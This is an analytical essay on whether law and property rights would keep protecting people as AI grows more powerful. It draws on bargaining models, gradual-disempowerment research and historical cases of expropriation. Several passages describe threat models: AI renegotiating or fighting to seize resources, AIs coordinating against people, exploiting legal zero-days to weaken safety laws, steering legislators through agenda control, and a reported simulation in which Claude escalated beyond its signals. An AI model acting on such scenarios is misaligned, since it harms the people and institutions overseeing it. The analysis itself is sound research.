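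If people could see everything that made AI stronger, they might be able to prevent a dangerous build-up just by threatening to attack. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses work by the political scientists Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who use similar reasoning to argue that preventive war requires some uncertainty about the build-up. This is a strong argument for monitoring chips and research, provided governments are willing to act on what they find.

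An AI might instead keep its promise because it values doing so. If people could verify this, the commitment problem would disappear, but AI models' current behaviour does little to help them verify it. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) compares what language models signalled with what they did in simulated nuclear crises. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went further than it had signalled 70% of the time. Deception is a normal part of such a contest, so this is weak evidence about how Claude would treat a real promise.

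#### Dividing power among many AIs

The model treats AI as a single party, and dividing its power would make a breach less tempting. Suppose ten AIs would have a 90% chance of winning together but only 9% each if they fought alone. If each would also lose 0.1 by fighting, none would attack alone. Goldstein suggests giving AIs different designs to make it harder for them to act together. He borrows an example from Schelling, in which a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob can't coordinate a rush. The protection would fail if the AIs learned to coordinate. Chadefaux points out that having more parties can also make a settlement harder to reach.

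People are not a single party either. A government that relied on AI, or a company that made money from it, would lose a lot by attacking it. So the preventive strike that the model predicts might never come, and people might reach the second period with AI already stronger.

### A new law instead of no law

In the model, people in that position would give way. With AI's chance of winning at 0.9, people can expect 1 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 0 from a war, so any settlement that leaves them something is better. Powell notes that in the usual form of the model, a side that knows the odds always prefers to make the necessary concession, however large, because fighting would destroy part of the prize. The law would therefore most likely be renegotiated. The courts might stay open and a legislature might pass the changes in the ordinary way, but people's share would fall from 0.8 to 0.2 or less.

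How much people kept would depend on the bargaining. They would keep 0.2 if they could make the final offer, but might keep nothing if AI could make it. Economic growth might soften the loss because, as Hanson argued, a small share of a vast economy could still be plenty.

People could also keep more if they could do more damage. If AI would lose 0.4 by fighting instead of 0.1, it would settle for 0.5, and people could keep up to half. Salib and Goldstein's proposed system for crippling chip production would be such a threat. But a permanent threat gives the other side a reason to get rid of it. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States into a war or a dictatorship, as Powell recounts. An AI that had to guard its chip factories for centuries might decide that fighting one war would be better.

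AI would gain most by changing the laws that disadvantage it most, such as those that give people a large share of the land and energy or the right to switch it off. It would gain much less by repealing the law against murder, unless people were in its way or could still threaten it. People's ability to fight back might therefore help them negotiate better terms, but it might also give AI its main reason to kill them.

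## Could the law stay in force and stop protecting people?

People could also lose what the law gives them without any threat or renegotiation. AIs might keep every contract, pay every tax and obey every court, and people might still end up with little income, little say in government, and eventually too little land or energy to live on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, and people slowly lose influence. This requires no sudden jump in AI's abilities and no plot. The AIs need not be misaligned, since each could do exactly what its owner asked.

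CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* gives the example of a company that makes hammers. Its owner can buy robots that make hammers much faster than her staff do, and AI agents to run the office. If she refuses, competitors that buy them will probably undercut her. If she accepts, nobody breaks a law, but her workers lose their wages, and before long she may just be approving decisions she no longer understands.

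### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence simply because institutions need them, and Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter even more. It is easy to overlook because no economy or state has ever managed without people.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. Companies sell coffee to ordinary people because those people have money, which they get mainly by selling their work. If AIs did the work, less money would reach people, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. The law already gives employers a reason to switch, because it requires them to pay human workers a minimum wage, keep them safe and contribute to their social security, and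 requires none of this for an AI.

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this helps explain why governments built schools and extended political rights, since they wanted educated workers and motivated armies. States that live off oil instead of taxes, known as rentier states, tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A state that lived off taxes on AI companies might become less responsive too. If machines also did its policing, it would depend on its citizens even less. But the oil states don't show that this outcome is inevitable. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, though it still taxes its citizens and depends on their work.

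Customs and beliefs have also depended on people for their survival. A belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to die out with them, which limits how harmful a lasting culture can be. That limit would weaken if AIs passed ideas to each other. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile, occasionally hostile character called Sydney. People wrote about Sydney online, and their writing entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour even in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it is an early case of a cultural pattern that spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

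People might get richer throughout this process while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to meet even basic needs. Whether relative disempowerment would lead to absolute disempowerment depends partly on how well people could hold on to what they own.

### The peaceful decline of the aristocracy

People would own nearly everything at the start of an automated economy, and Trammell and Patel expect the richest of them to end up with nearly all of it. The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts this would happen by default. Landed aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system, yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players at best. In many countries this happened peacefully.

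Millidge gives several reasons. The best returns came from new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, and knowing how to run an estate was little help in choosing between them. Aristocrats who avoided choosing by investing a little in everything would still have missed out, because nobody can buy shares in companies that don't exist yet, and founders who need little outside money keep most of the gains. Landlords also couldn't set a rent that captured all the profit from a factory on their land, because they didn't know how much it would earn. They could nearly do so with farms, because harvests were more predictable.

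Owners can lose most of their share of the economy a little at a time, even while getting much richer. If they keep 99% of their share in each round of growth, they will have lost half of it after about 69 rounds and nine tenths after about 229. If the economy grows by 5% a round, their wealth will still be about 14 times as large after 69 rounds and about 7,100 times as large after 229.

How fast the owners' share shrinks depends heavily on what they lose. In this example, newcomers take 1% of everything the owners have in each round. If newcomers took only 1% of the growth, the owners' share would take about 1,450 rounds to halve. If they took half of the growth, it would take about 29. Millidge thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of new value, but this is a guess. The owners' spending also reduces their share. If their investments and the economy both grow by 10% a year,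 and they spend a tenth of their return, their share will halve in about 76 years even if newcomers take nothing.

The aristocrats lost ground to other people, whom their children could marry. Under present law, today's owners would also lose ground only to other people, because AIs can't own property. Keeping that rule would keep legal ownership with humans, but not necessarily control. Shareholders already leave most decisions to managers who know the business better, and they would understand AI managers even less. Still, the aristocrats' history offers some encouragement to anyone who mainly wants to live comfortably, because many of their descendants, Millidge notes, probably live no worse than they would have without the Industrial Revolution.

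### When a smaller share means less to live on

A shrinking share does little harm when the economy can make more of what people want to buy, but the economy can't make more land. If the price of land rises in step with the economy, then after 69 rounds in the example above, the economy is 29 times as large and the owners are 14 times as rich, so they can buy only about half as much land as before. People who never owned anything would be much worse off.

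Kulveit and colleagues think AIs might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people could not afford necessities, even as the economy grew. A farmer who sold her wheat field to a company building a data centre would profit, but bread would become slightly more expensive. If enough farmers did the same, some people would go hungry, even though every sale was voluntary and legal.

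Taxes could push people off land they already own. Suppose a retired woman has an income of 40,000 a year and pays 1,000 of it in tax, at an annual rate of 1%, on a plot worth 100,000. If the value of the plot rises 29-fold and her income only doubles, the tax will take 29,000 of her 80,000. She could sell the plot for 2.9 million, but other land would be more expensive too. A legislature could easily exempt people's homes if its members still had a reason to care about the people living in them.

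### Contracts and lobbying

People could lose their property much faster through contracts. *Superintelligence and Law*, by the law professor Noam Kolt, quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI all the world's laws and financial information and telling it to make as much profit as it legally could. Schneier expected it to find new tricks, some so far beyond human comprehension that nobody would ever notice them. For example, it might sell pensions that pay well for years but contain a clause that transfers the customer's house if several events coincide. That combination would look unlikely to the customer, but the AI would have worked out that it will probably happen. Courts in many countries can strike out grossly unfair terms, but a judge first has to understand what the clause does. The customer could have her own AI read the contract, which would help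 if that AI was as capable as the seller's and really acted in her interest.

Kolt also worries about harm that no single contract causes. Billions of AI agents might rapidly make individually harmless decisions that together cause destruction, and a court wouldn't find a wrongdoer.

Companies can also lobby for laws that suit them. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. As automated companies earned more of the economy's income, they would have more to spend on lobbying, and they could seek favorable laws without wishing people any harm. One might ask for quicker building permits and another for an exemption from a rule requiring human staff, and legislators might find each request reasonable.

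AI could influence legislators by choosing which options they see. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux of the research organisation RAND calls this agenda control, and considers it subtler than AI replacing human decision-makers or joining the groups that make decisions. A minister who picks one of three bills an AI has drafted still makes the decision, but she never learns about a fourth that would have suited voters better.

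### AIs as users and makers of law

*Superintelligence and Law* predicts that AI agents will be subject to law, use contracts and courts, and help make and enforce the law. AI agents cannot sue in their own name, but websites already let them hire people to act for them. AI has also begun to help draft laws and judgments. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written, and the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it will use AI to draft national laws. Some US federal judges have used AI to research and draft opinions.

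An AI that helps write the rules for AIs has a conflict of interest. For instance, an agent drafting cryptocurrency regulations could make them lenient so that AIs could trade more freely. Anthropic credits several Claude models as co-authors of the constitution it trains Claude on, and says they often wrote the first draft of a passage. Separating the legislature from the courts might provide little protection if the AI drafting statutes and the AI judging cases run on the same model, since they would share its biases.

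Laws written by AIs could also remain in force and be enforced well, yet work against people. New rules could appear faster than anyone could learn them, and judgments could rest on reasoning that no human could follow. Some rules might be impossible for humans to keep. For example, a statute requiring every driver to start braking within a twentieth of a second of a hazard appearing would apply equally to humans and AIs, but it would effectively ban humans from driving. If AIs also detected and punished every breach, people who openly broke such a law to challenge it might be penalized before they could get a hearing.

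### Gaps that nobody has noticed

Existing laws may contain flaws that an AI could use. In computer security, a zero-day is a flaw that a program's makers don't yet know about. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, apply the term to a legal flaw that is newly discovered from outside the legal system and takes effect at once, without a court case. The flaw must also seriously disrupt government or another part of society, and take weeks or months to repair.

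A legal flaw can go unnoticed for years and then disrupt a government. In 2017, Australia discovered that some members of its parliament were dual citizens under other countries' laws, although its constitution had barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. The deputy prime minister had to resign, the government's majority was in danger, and the crisis lasted about 18 months, even though nobody had changed the law. In 2013, New Zealand found that officials had been administering oaths of office incorrectly, which invalidated numerous appointments.

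Sadler and Sherburn worry that an AI could save up several such flaws and reveal them while a regulator was dealing with an emergency, or use one to invalidate part of an AI safety law. They don't think the flaws would necessarily be catastrophic in themselves. To test whether AI could find them, they had lawyers plant flaws in real statutes, typically spending 3 to 10 hours on each, and set six models to look for them. The best model found 10%, with a margin of error so wide that its true rate could have been close to zero. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier and have since been replaced by much stronger ones, so the result is a poor guide to what AI can do now.

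The same skill would help people trying to repair the law. The test asked the models to act as reviewers for Australia's parliamentary drafting office, checking legislation before it took effect. A parliament could have AI search all its statutes, but it would then have to pass a correction for every flaw. Someone who wanted to cause trouble would need only one flaw that parliament had missed or not yet fixed.

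### When norms change

Many legal protections also depend on people exercising their own judgement. Suppose a statute requires a human to approve every refusal of a loan. A clerk who wrongly overrules the AI will have to explain herself, while one who wrongly goes along with it probably won't. After a few years, approving whatever the AI recommends might become the norm. The statute would still be in force and a clerk would still sign every refusal, but applicants would no longer get a human decision.

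*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how people defer to AI in private life. The study examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, apparently sent them, and came back for the next one. Some who sent messages that Claude had drafted later regretted it.

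Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who was giving ratings could explain this. Users also gave these conversations above-average ratings, so training models to please users might make the models more willing to take over decisions. The study covers private life, so it is weak evidence about how voters or officials would behave. But it suggests that people may hand over decisions without being pressed to, because they like doing so.

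Boudreaux proposes tracking how often people overrule AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how broad the AI's authority is. A drop in how often people overrule the AI is hard to interpret, because its advice may have improved. An inspector could learn more by slipping obviously bad recommendations into a clerk's queue and counting how many the clerk approves.

### Would people let it happen?

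*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that scenarios like Kulveit's treat people as passive. These scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, although disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to stop power looms from replacing them, and in 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI. The workers AI displaces are often highly skilled, so they may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

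People may also act before the harm arrives, and their expectations can change the outcome. Depositors who expect a bank to fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money, while voters who expect AI to take over may prevent it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval that is set off by expectations of very powerful AI and is large enough to redirect AI's development. He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union's protections for workers and the Chinese Communist Party's control over the economy could each change how AI spreads, which makes a single worldwide slide less likely.

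These are good reasons not to treat gradual disempowerment as inevitable, but resistance can fail. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, that a government may emerge stronger from suppressing unrest, and that disempowerment could continue for a long time before anything interrupted it. Resistance works best while employers and governments still need people. A strike hurts an employer only if the strikers are hard to replace, and a revolt is more likely to succeed if the police might refuse to put it down. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make both less effective. People would therefore probably have to resist well before most of them had lost their jobs.

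Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give reasons to think there will be time. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find a better way to run them. In a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, two of the three expected that transformative effects would take decades and that people would stay in control, spending more and more of their work on controlling AI.

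Slow change would give legislatures time to respond, but it would not by itself rule out gradual disempowerment, which is slow by definition. Slow institutions also take a long time to reform themselves, and Kapoor and colleagues agree that today's institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose.

People would start with all the votes, which is a great advantage. They could vote to exempt homes from land taxes, limit lobbying, insist on laws that humans can understand, and tax AI companies to give everyone an income. Millidge expects people's political power to outlast their economic power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people who lose their influence are permanently disempowered only if they also lose every realistic means of regaining it. A country might hand many decisions to AI and still be fairly safe if its voters could take those decisions back.

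Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such laws would be enough. Taxpayers have some power over a government that needs their money, but if people lived on payments from the state, the state would have power over them. Limits on AI would cost companies money, so companies would look for ways around them. The strongest economies might also be in countries where people had the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

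Voters could respond by protecting their power as well as their income. They might, for example, support laws that keep humans in the police and the army even where machines would be cheaper, so that a government would still need people's cooperation. Such laws would have to pass before the state stopped depending on voters. But at that stage most voters would probably have rising incomes and better services, and few might want to pay for protection against a danger they could not yet see.

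## How have legal protections fared when power shifted before?

Both sides of the AI debate cite what happened in the past to the rights of people who lost power to others. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that strong groups have seldom taken everything from weak ones, that they have usually suffered heavy losses when they did, and that the worst cases involved peoples who shared no legal system. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that until fairly recently people did not even respect the property of humans from other cultures. *On owning galaxies* asks why the Spanish would not simply have taken the Aztecs' gold.

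Each side chose examples that support its view, so the examples can't show how often the strong rob the weak. They are more useful for showing what did and didn't protect weaker people.

### Russia under War Communism

Assadi's main evidence that expropriation is ruinous comes from Russia. After seizing power in late 1917, the Bolsheviks confiscated landed estates, banks and factories. From 1918 they also took grain from peasants by force, giving little or nothing in return. *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich, 2012) estimates output on the territory that became the Soviet Union, as a percentage of its 1913 level.

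| Year | Large-scale industry | Agriculture | Income per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 73 | 80 | 77 |
| 1918 | 31 | 61 | 47 |
| 1919 | 17 | 53 | 41 |
| 1920 | 17 | 50 | 41 |
| 1921 | 16 | 45 | 37 |
| 1922 | 22 | 54 | 43 |

Hunger and disease may have killed more than five million people. Russia was also fighting a civil war, but Harrison and Markevich think it likely that Bolshevik policy, including widespread confiscation, disrupted the economy first. Half of the fall in large-scale industrial output came in 1918, before the heaviest fighting, and output fell most in the sectors that the Bolsheviks nationalised early. Between 1917 and 1919, peasants cut the area they sowed by a fifth in provinces where armies fought and by 12% in provinces that saw no violence.

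This supports Assadi's claim that expropriation can harm a country. It harmed the Bolsheviks much less, since they won the civil war and stayed in power. They abandoned War Communism in 1921 only when sailors at Kronstadt and peasants in Tambov threatened to start another civil war. Stalin returned to confiscating grain a few years later.

The damage from the Bolsheviks' seizures also depended on whom they robbed. Peasants who expected to lose their surplus grain had little reason to grow any, so the towns went hungry. Landlords had contributed much less work, and peasant communities took over much of their land, which won the Bolsheviks some loyalty. When the government relaxed its policies in 1921, it let peasants sell grain again but did not return the landlords' estates. In an economy run by AIs, the AIs would be in the peasants' position and people living off investments in the landlords'.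 Russia's collapse is therefore a strong warning against robbing those who do the work, but a weaker one against robbing those who only own property.

Assadi could reply that the peasants should have feared being next. They helped dispossess the landlords, and within about a year the government was taking the peasants' grain. This is a good example of the danger he describes, but it did not stop the peasants from joining in.

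### The Cherokee

Treaties guaranteed the Cherokee their homeland, which included parts of Georgia and neighbouring states, and the American constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the country. *Indian Removal and the Cherokee Cases* (Crepelle, 2025) describes a nation with European-style farms and a literacy rate three times that of its white neighbours. The Cherokee adopted a constitution with three branches of government in 1827, and they had a supreme court before Georgia did. But Georgia did not let Indians vote in its elections, and later barred them from testifying in cases involving white people.

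The Cherokee's progress seems to have made Georgia more impatient, because it undermined the argument that they were savages who had to leave. Georgia declared Cherokee laws void and claimed the gold that prospectors had found on Cherokee land. In May 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, by 102 votes to 97 in the House of Representatives. That December Georgia hanged a Cherokee man two days after its governor received a Supreme Court writ in his case. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but President Andrew Jackson refused to enforce the ruling.

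In 1835 federal negotiators signed a treaty with a minority faction that the Cherokee government had not authorised. The treaty exchanged the Cherokee homeland for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma, according to Native America Calling, a radio programme. The army forced most of the remaining Cherokee west in 1838. *The price of Cherokee removal* (Gregg and Wishart, 2012) estimates that considerably fewer people died than the usual figure of 4,000. Removal still cost the Cherokee more, as a share of a year's output, than any major war has cost Americans. Their largest loss came from the government paying them less for their land than it was worth.

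#### Did removal pay?

Assadi blames the removal of Native people on Jackson's racism and on the government's failure to keep white settlers out. He contrasts removal with the policy of Thomas Jefferson, who wanted Native people to take up modern farming and give up the land they would no longer need. Assadi considers Jackson's breach of faith irrational because it led nations further west to stop trusting American promises, which made later wars worse. But the two presidents differed less than this suggests. Crepelle notes that Jefferson proposed moving eastern tribes across the Mississippi as early as 1803 and thought the United States could easily crush them.

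Removal was expensive. Gregg and Wishart estimate that American taxpayers bore about 44% of the cost of removing the Cherokee. A war to remove the Seminole from Florida cost about $30 million, roughly a year's federal budget. According to the history website Bunk, removal took a fifth of the federal budget in both 1837 and 1838.

The gains were large too. The government spent about $75 million expelling Native nations, and politicians expected this to open 100 million acres to cotton. At $1.25 an acre, the legal minimum for public land, the land would have sold for $125 million, though not all at once. The planters who wanted it didn't pay most of the cost of removal, so they may have profited even if many taxpayers lost money.

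The later wars are also weaker evidence for Assadi's account than they first appear. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?* summarises a study by Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney, who found that treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830, after which war gradually became the usual way to settle disputes. The timing fits Assadi's account, but Anderson and McChesney emphasise the role of the standing army, as Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* describes. Before the 1840s, settlers who wanted Native land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias, so they preferred to negotiate. Once a standing army could do the fighting, they had less reason to negotiate. Armed machines could make force even easier to use for whoever controlled them.

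#### Rights that weakened with their owners

Yudkowsky and Soares also oversimplify when they say that people ignored other cultures' property until recently. Carlos, Feir and Redish show in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* that the early United States recognised Native nations as sovereign and bought land from them. The country had little money and no standing army, and the nations could have sided with European powers. In 1792 Jefferson wrote that intruders on Native land risked a war that would cost other Americans a thousand times what the intruders' settlements were worth.

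As the settler population grew, Native nations gave up land sooner and the language of their treaties became harsher. In 1871 Congress stopped making treaties with them. Wood (1992) concludes in *The elasticity of force* that the government used its military strength to push down the price of Native land. This fits the bargaining model of war, in which a side that grows weaker has to accept worse terms even if nobody fights.

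White Americans do not seem to have feared that their own property would be taken next. Carlos and colleagues argue that settlers' property became more secure as Native property became less so. In 1840, two years after the army marched the Cherokee west, Alexis de Tocqueville wrote that no country loved property more than the United States. White farmers could see that the government was robbing people it had marked out as different, so they kept investing, and on the whole they were right to. This is strong evidence against relying on fear of precedent to protect people who are easy to tell apart from everyone else.

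Assadi is right, though, that the government seldom took everything without payment. Slate's *The True Cost of the Louisiana Purchase* (2017) counts about $2.6 billion paid to Native nations between 1804 and 2012 for land in the Louisiana Territory, far less than the land was worth. In Michigan, where settlers wanted the land less, only 651 of roughly 8,000 Native people moved west. Some of the others bought land with savings from treaty payments. California's nations fared much worse. In 1851 they signed treaties that left them about 8.5 million acres, but the Senate refused to ratify the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost the land without compensation. One senator explained that the whole army could not have kept miners off the land.

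Broken promises can regain some force if the legal order lasts. In 2020 the Supreme Court held in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* that Congress had never abolished the reservation it had promised to the Creek, another nation that the government had removed. The Wilson Center's *Unworthy Republic* quotes the opinion's opening, "On the far end of the Trail of Tears was a promise". The ruling mattered to living Creek citizens, but it came more than 180 years too late to help the people the government had driven from their homes.

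### Tasmania

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything was clearly rational for the colonists. When the British arrived in 1803, the island's people had been isolated for about 10,000 years and had neither guns nor a central government. Settlers put sheep on Aboriginal hunting grounds. In the fighting that followed, mostly in the 1820s, more than 200 colonists and many more Aboriginal people died. The colonial government then moved most of the survivors, around 200 people, to Flinders Island, where most of them soon died.

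The war was a burden for a small colony. In 1830 the government sent more than 2,000 men in a line across the settled districts to drive Aboriginal people out, and the men captured two. But the colonists ended up with the whole island, and they had not depended on Aboriginal people for labour or trade.

Assadi stresses that the two peoples did not start out in the same property system and says that the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with, but this is only partly right. British officials regarded Aboriginal people as subjects of the Crown, and Governor George Arthur issued picture boards showing that a colonist who killed an Aboriginal man would hang, as would an Aboriginal man who killed a colonist. In practice, the courts hardly ever punished colonists for killing Aboriginal people. Negotiation was also possible. The last groups left the main island after talks with a government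 agent, George Augustus Robinson, and the historian Henry Reynolds has argued that they believed they had made an agreement, which the government then broke. Descendants of the Tasmanians form an Aboriginal community in Tasmania today, although Assadi describes the Tasmanians as basically extinct.

### Nobles and princes

Conquerors let local people keep more when they needed them to run the country. Assadi told Filan that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles because this made Mexico easier to govern, and that cities such as Tlaxcala kept some of their land. Tlaxcala had supplied much of the army that defeated the Aztecs in 1521, so the Spanish had good reason to reward it. Descendants of the emperor Moctezuma still received a pension from the Mexican government in the 1930s.

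But *On owning galaxies* is right about the gold. The Spanish took what they found and tortured the last emperor, Cuauhtémoc, to make him reveal more. Ordinary people did much worse than the nobles. The Crown let individual Spaniards demand tribute and labour from whole towns. Native villages could own land under Spanish law and sue to defend it, sometimes successfully, but epidemics, war and forced labour killed most of the population within a century. These deaths deprived the Spanish of workers, which gave the Crown a selfish reason to limit abuse, but not a strong enough one to prevent it.

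In India, the British left hundreds of princes on their thrones because it was cheaper to rule through them. The princes lost control of foreign policy but kept most of their revenues and palaces. In the 1840s and 1850s, the East India Company annexed several states, often because a ruler had died without a natural heir. Some of the dispossessed joined the rebellion of 1857, during which the British lost control of much of northern India for months. The next year Queen Victoria promised to honour the princes' treaties, and Britain largely gave up annexing their states. Of all these cases, this one gives Assadi's argument the most support, because the British learned that seizing a few states had alarmed people whose cooperation they needed.

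Assadi notes that the royal house of Hyderabad lost its lands only in 1948, after British rule had ended. This also shows how much the princes had depended on being useful to Britain. The new Indian government sent its army into Hyderabad that year. It had persuaded most other princes to join India peacefully, and the constitution guaranteed them annual payments. In 1970 the president withdrew recognition from the princes, but the Supreme Court struck down the order. A year later Parliament amended the constitution to end the payments. Many princes remained wealthy, but the constitutional guarantee and the court ruling had protected their pensions for only about two decades. Ending the pensions did the government almost no harm, and ordinary owners had little reason to think their own property would be next.

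### English enclosure

English villagers lived under the same law as the landowners who dispossessed them, though most villagers had no vote. Many had the right to graze a cow or gather firewood on common land. Parliament passed several thousand acts, mostly between 1750 and 1850, that ended these rights village by village and divided the land into private plots. Landowners dominated Parliament, and those who owned most of a village's land could usually get an act even if many of their neighbours objected.

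When common land was enclosed, villagers who could prove a legal right to use it usually got a plot in exchange. The plot might be too small to feed a cow, and its new owner had to fence it and pay a share of the legal costs, so many sold. Labourers who had used the common only by custom generally got nothing. Historians still disagree about how many people enclosure ruined and how much it improved harvests. Enclosure provoked some riots, but landowners' main costs were lawyers, surveyors and fences, and they could expect higher rents in return.

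Enclosure encouraged landowners to invest by making their own rights clearer, and it did not frighten owners in general. So a legislature can take property from the weak while making the property of the strong more secure. Compensation depended on having a kind of claim that the landowners' Parliament recognized.

### What protected people

These cases support Assadi's claim that total seizure is rare fairly well, but not his claim that it mostly happens to people outside a shared legal order. The table compares the groups by whether they were inside a shared legal order and whether the stronger party needed them.

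| Group | Inside the stronger party's legal order? | Did the stronger party need them? | What they kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian landlords | Yes, until the revolution | No | Very little |
| Russian peasants | Yes | Yes, for food | Land to farm and, from 1921, the right to sell grain |
| Cherokee | Partly | No | Some payment, and land further west |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | On paper | No | Almost nothing |
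| Aztec nobles | After the conquest | Yes | Titles and some estates |
| Indian princes under Britain | Partly, by treaty | Yes | Thrones and most revenues |
| Indian princes by 1971 | Yes | No | Private wealth |
| English commoners | Yes | As labourers, but not as users of the common | Small plots or nothing |

In this small sample, usefulness is a better predictor of how people fared than legal standing. Legal standing still got some commoners a plot of land, gave the Cherokee a hearing and let the Indian princes keep their private fortunes. But it did not stop a stronger party from taking what it badly wanted and could easily get.

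Taking part of what people own can also be profitable when taking everything would not be. Assadi told Filan that Jefferson imagined Native farmers might need about a tenth of their land and would give up the rest in a semi-coerced sale. Assadi thinks the plan was economically rational, though he doesn't call it just. He also accepts that people who fought a war with AIs might, like the Cherokee, keep something, but less than the law had promised them.

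### How AI would differ

Most conquerors needed people to work the land. Assadi describes how the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded the Mongols not to kill the people of conquered China and turn their fields into pasture, by arguing that living farmers could pay taxes. The same argument would not save people from AIs that had robots to farm. So the many conquests in which the defeated kept their homes and fields are weaker evidence that people would be safe from advanced AI than they seem.

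Conquerors also shared a human nature with the people they conquered, and could marry, convert and pity them. Davy Crockett, a Tennessee congressman who had fought under Jackson, called the Indian Removal Act wicked and voted against it, although he knew he would lose his seat for it. The act would have failed in the House if three of its supporters had voted as he did. AIs might have no such sympathy, or they might have learned it from human writing. If they had it, their goodwill would help protect people, along with the law.

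Rivalry between stronger powers protected weaker peoples for a time. The Creek played the French, British, Spanish and Americans off against each other. Native nations lost much of this advantage after France gave up its claims east of the Mississippi in 1763 and as other European powers later withdrew. People might similarly protect themselves by bargaining with competing AIs, but only while the AIs kept competing and had some use for human support.

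In other ways people would start from a much better position than the Aztecs or Tasmanians. Conquerors arrived with their own laws and armies, whereas AIs are being developed under human law, in companies owned by people, who choose how to train them. Assadi thinks expropriation is more likely if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs suddenly confronts humanity than if many kinds of AI gradually join human organisations. The contrast between Tasmania and princely India gives this view some support.

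However, groups that develop within a legal order are not necessarily loyal to it. The Bolsheviks, the English landowners and the government of independent India all came from within the societies whose property rules they changed. The landowners and the Indian government changed the rules through Parliament, which an invading army could not have done. AIs that had gained influence over legislatures could also change property rules through legislation.

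People might also have less time to respond than the Cherokee had. The Cherokee signed their first treaty with the United States in 1785, 53 years before the forced march west. In that time they built farms, schools and a government, and developed a legal case that won in the Supreme Court, but they never gained the power to make a president enforce the ruling. People still have that kind of power over AI, and the useful time to secure it is before AIs no longer need people.

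## Can any legal order be expected to last indefinitely?

India's constitution guaranteed pensions to the country's princes, and the guarantee lasted about two decades. Many constitutions do not last that long. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton traced the constitutions of every independent state except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006, and estimated that half end by age 18.

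Trammell and Patel's forecast depends on the law holding for a century or more, longer than the few decades that someone hoping to live out an ordinary life on savings would need.

### Constitutions and states

Elkins and colleagues identified 792 constitutions, of which 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended, and 192 were still in force. They did not count an amendment made under a constitution's own procedure as an ending. The average lifespan is hard to calculate because nobody knows how long the 192 surviving constitutions will last. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, addresses this by estimating the risk of ending at each age from all the constitutions that reached that age.

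By this method, constitutions last a mean of 17 years, and only 19% reach 50 years. Those of Western Europe typically last 32 years and those of Africa about 10. Lifespans have become shorter, averaging 21 years up to the First World War and 12 since. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports a later count in which only 14 of 900 constitutions had reached 100 years, though many were too recent to have done so.

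Constitutions are most at risk at around ten and thirty-five years old, and seem to become more secure only as they approach fifty. But the average risk can fall with age even if no individual constitution becomes safer, because the fragile ones tend to end sooner. Suppose half of all constitutions have a 6% risk of ending each year and the other half have a 1% risk, and neither figure changes. The average risk starts at 3.5%. After fifty years, nearly all the fragile ones have ended, and the average risk among the survivors is about 1.3%.

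Constitutions that are easy to amend tend to last much longer. Elkins and colleagues estimate that they have a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for those that are hard to amend. Part of the reason is that a ruler who can amend a constitution doesn't need to discard it. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election, and he declared it void in 1937. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia got their term limits lifted by amendment, and their constitutions survived. Anyone who had relied on those limits still lost them, so a constitution's survival doesn't guarantee that its original protections will last.

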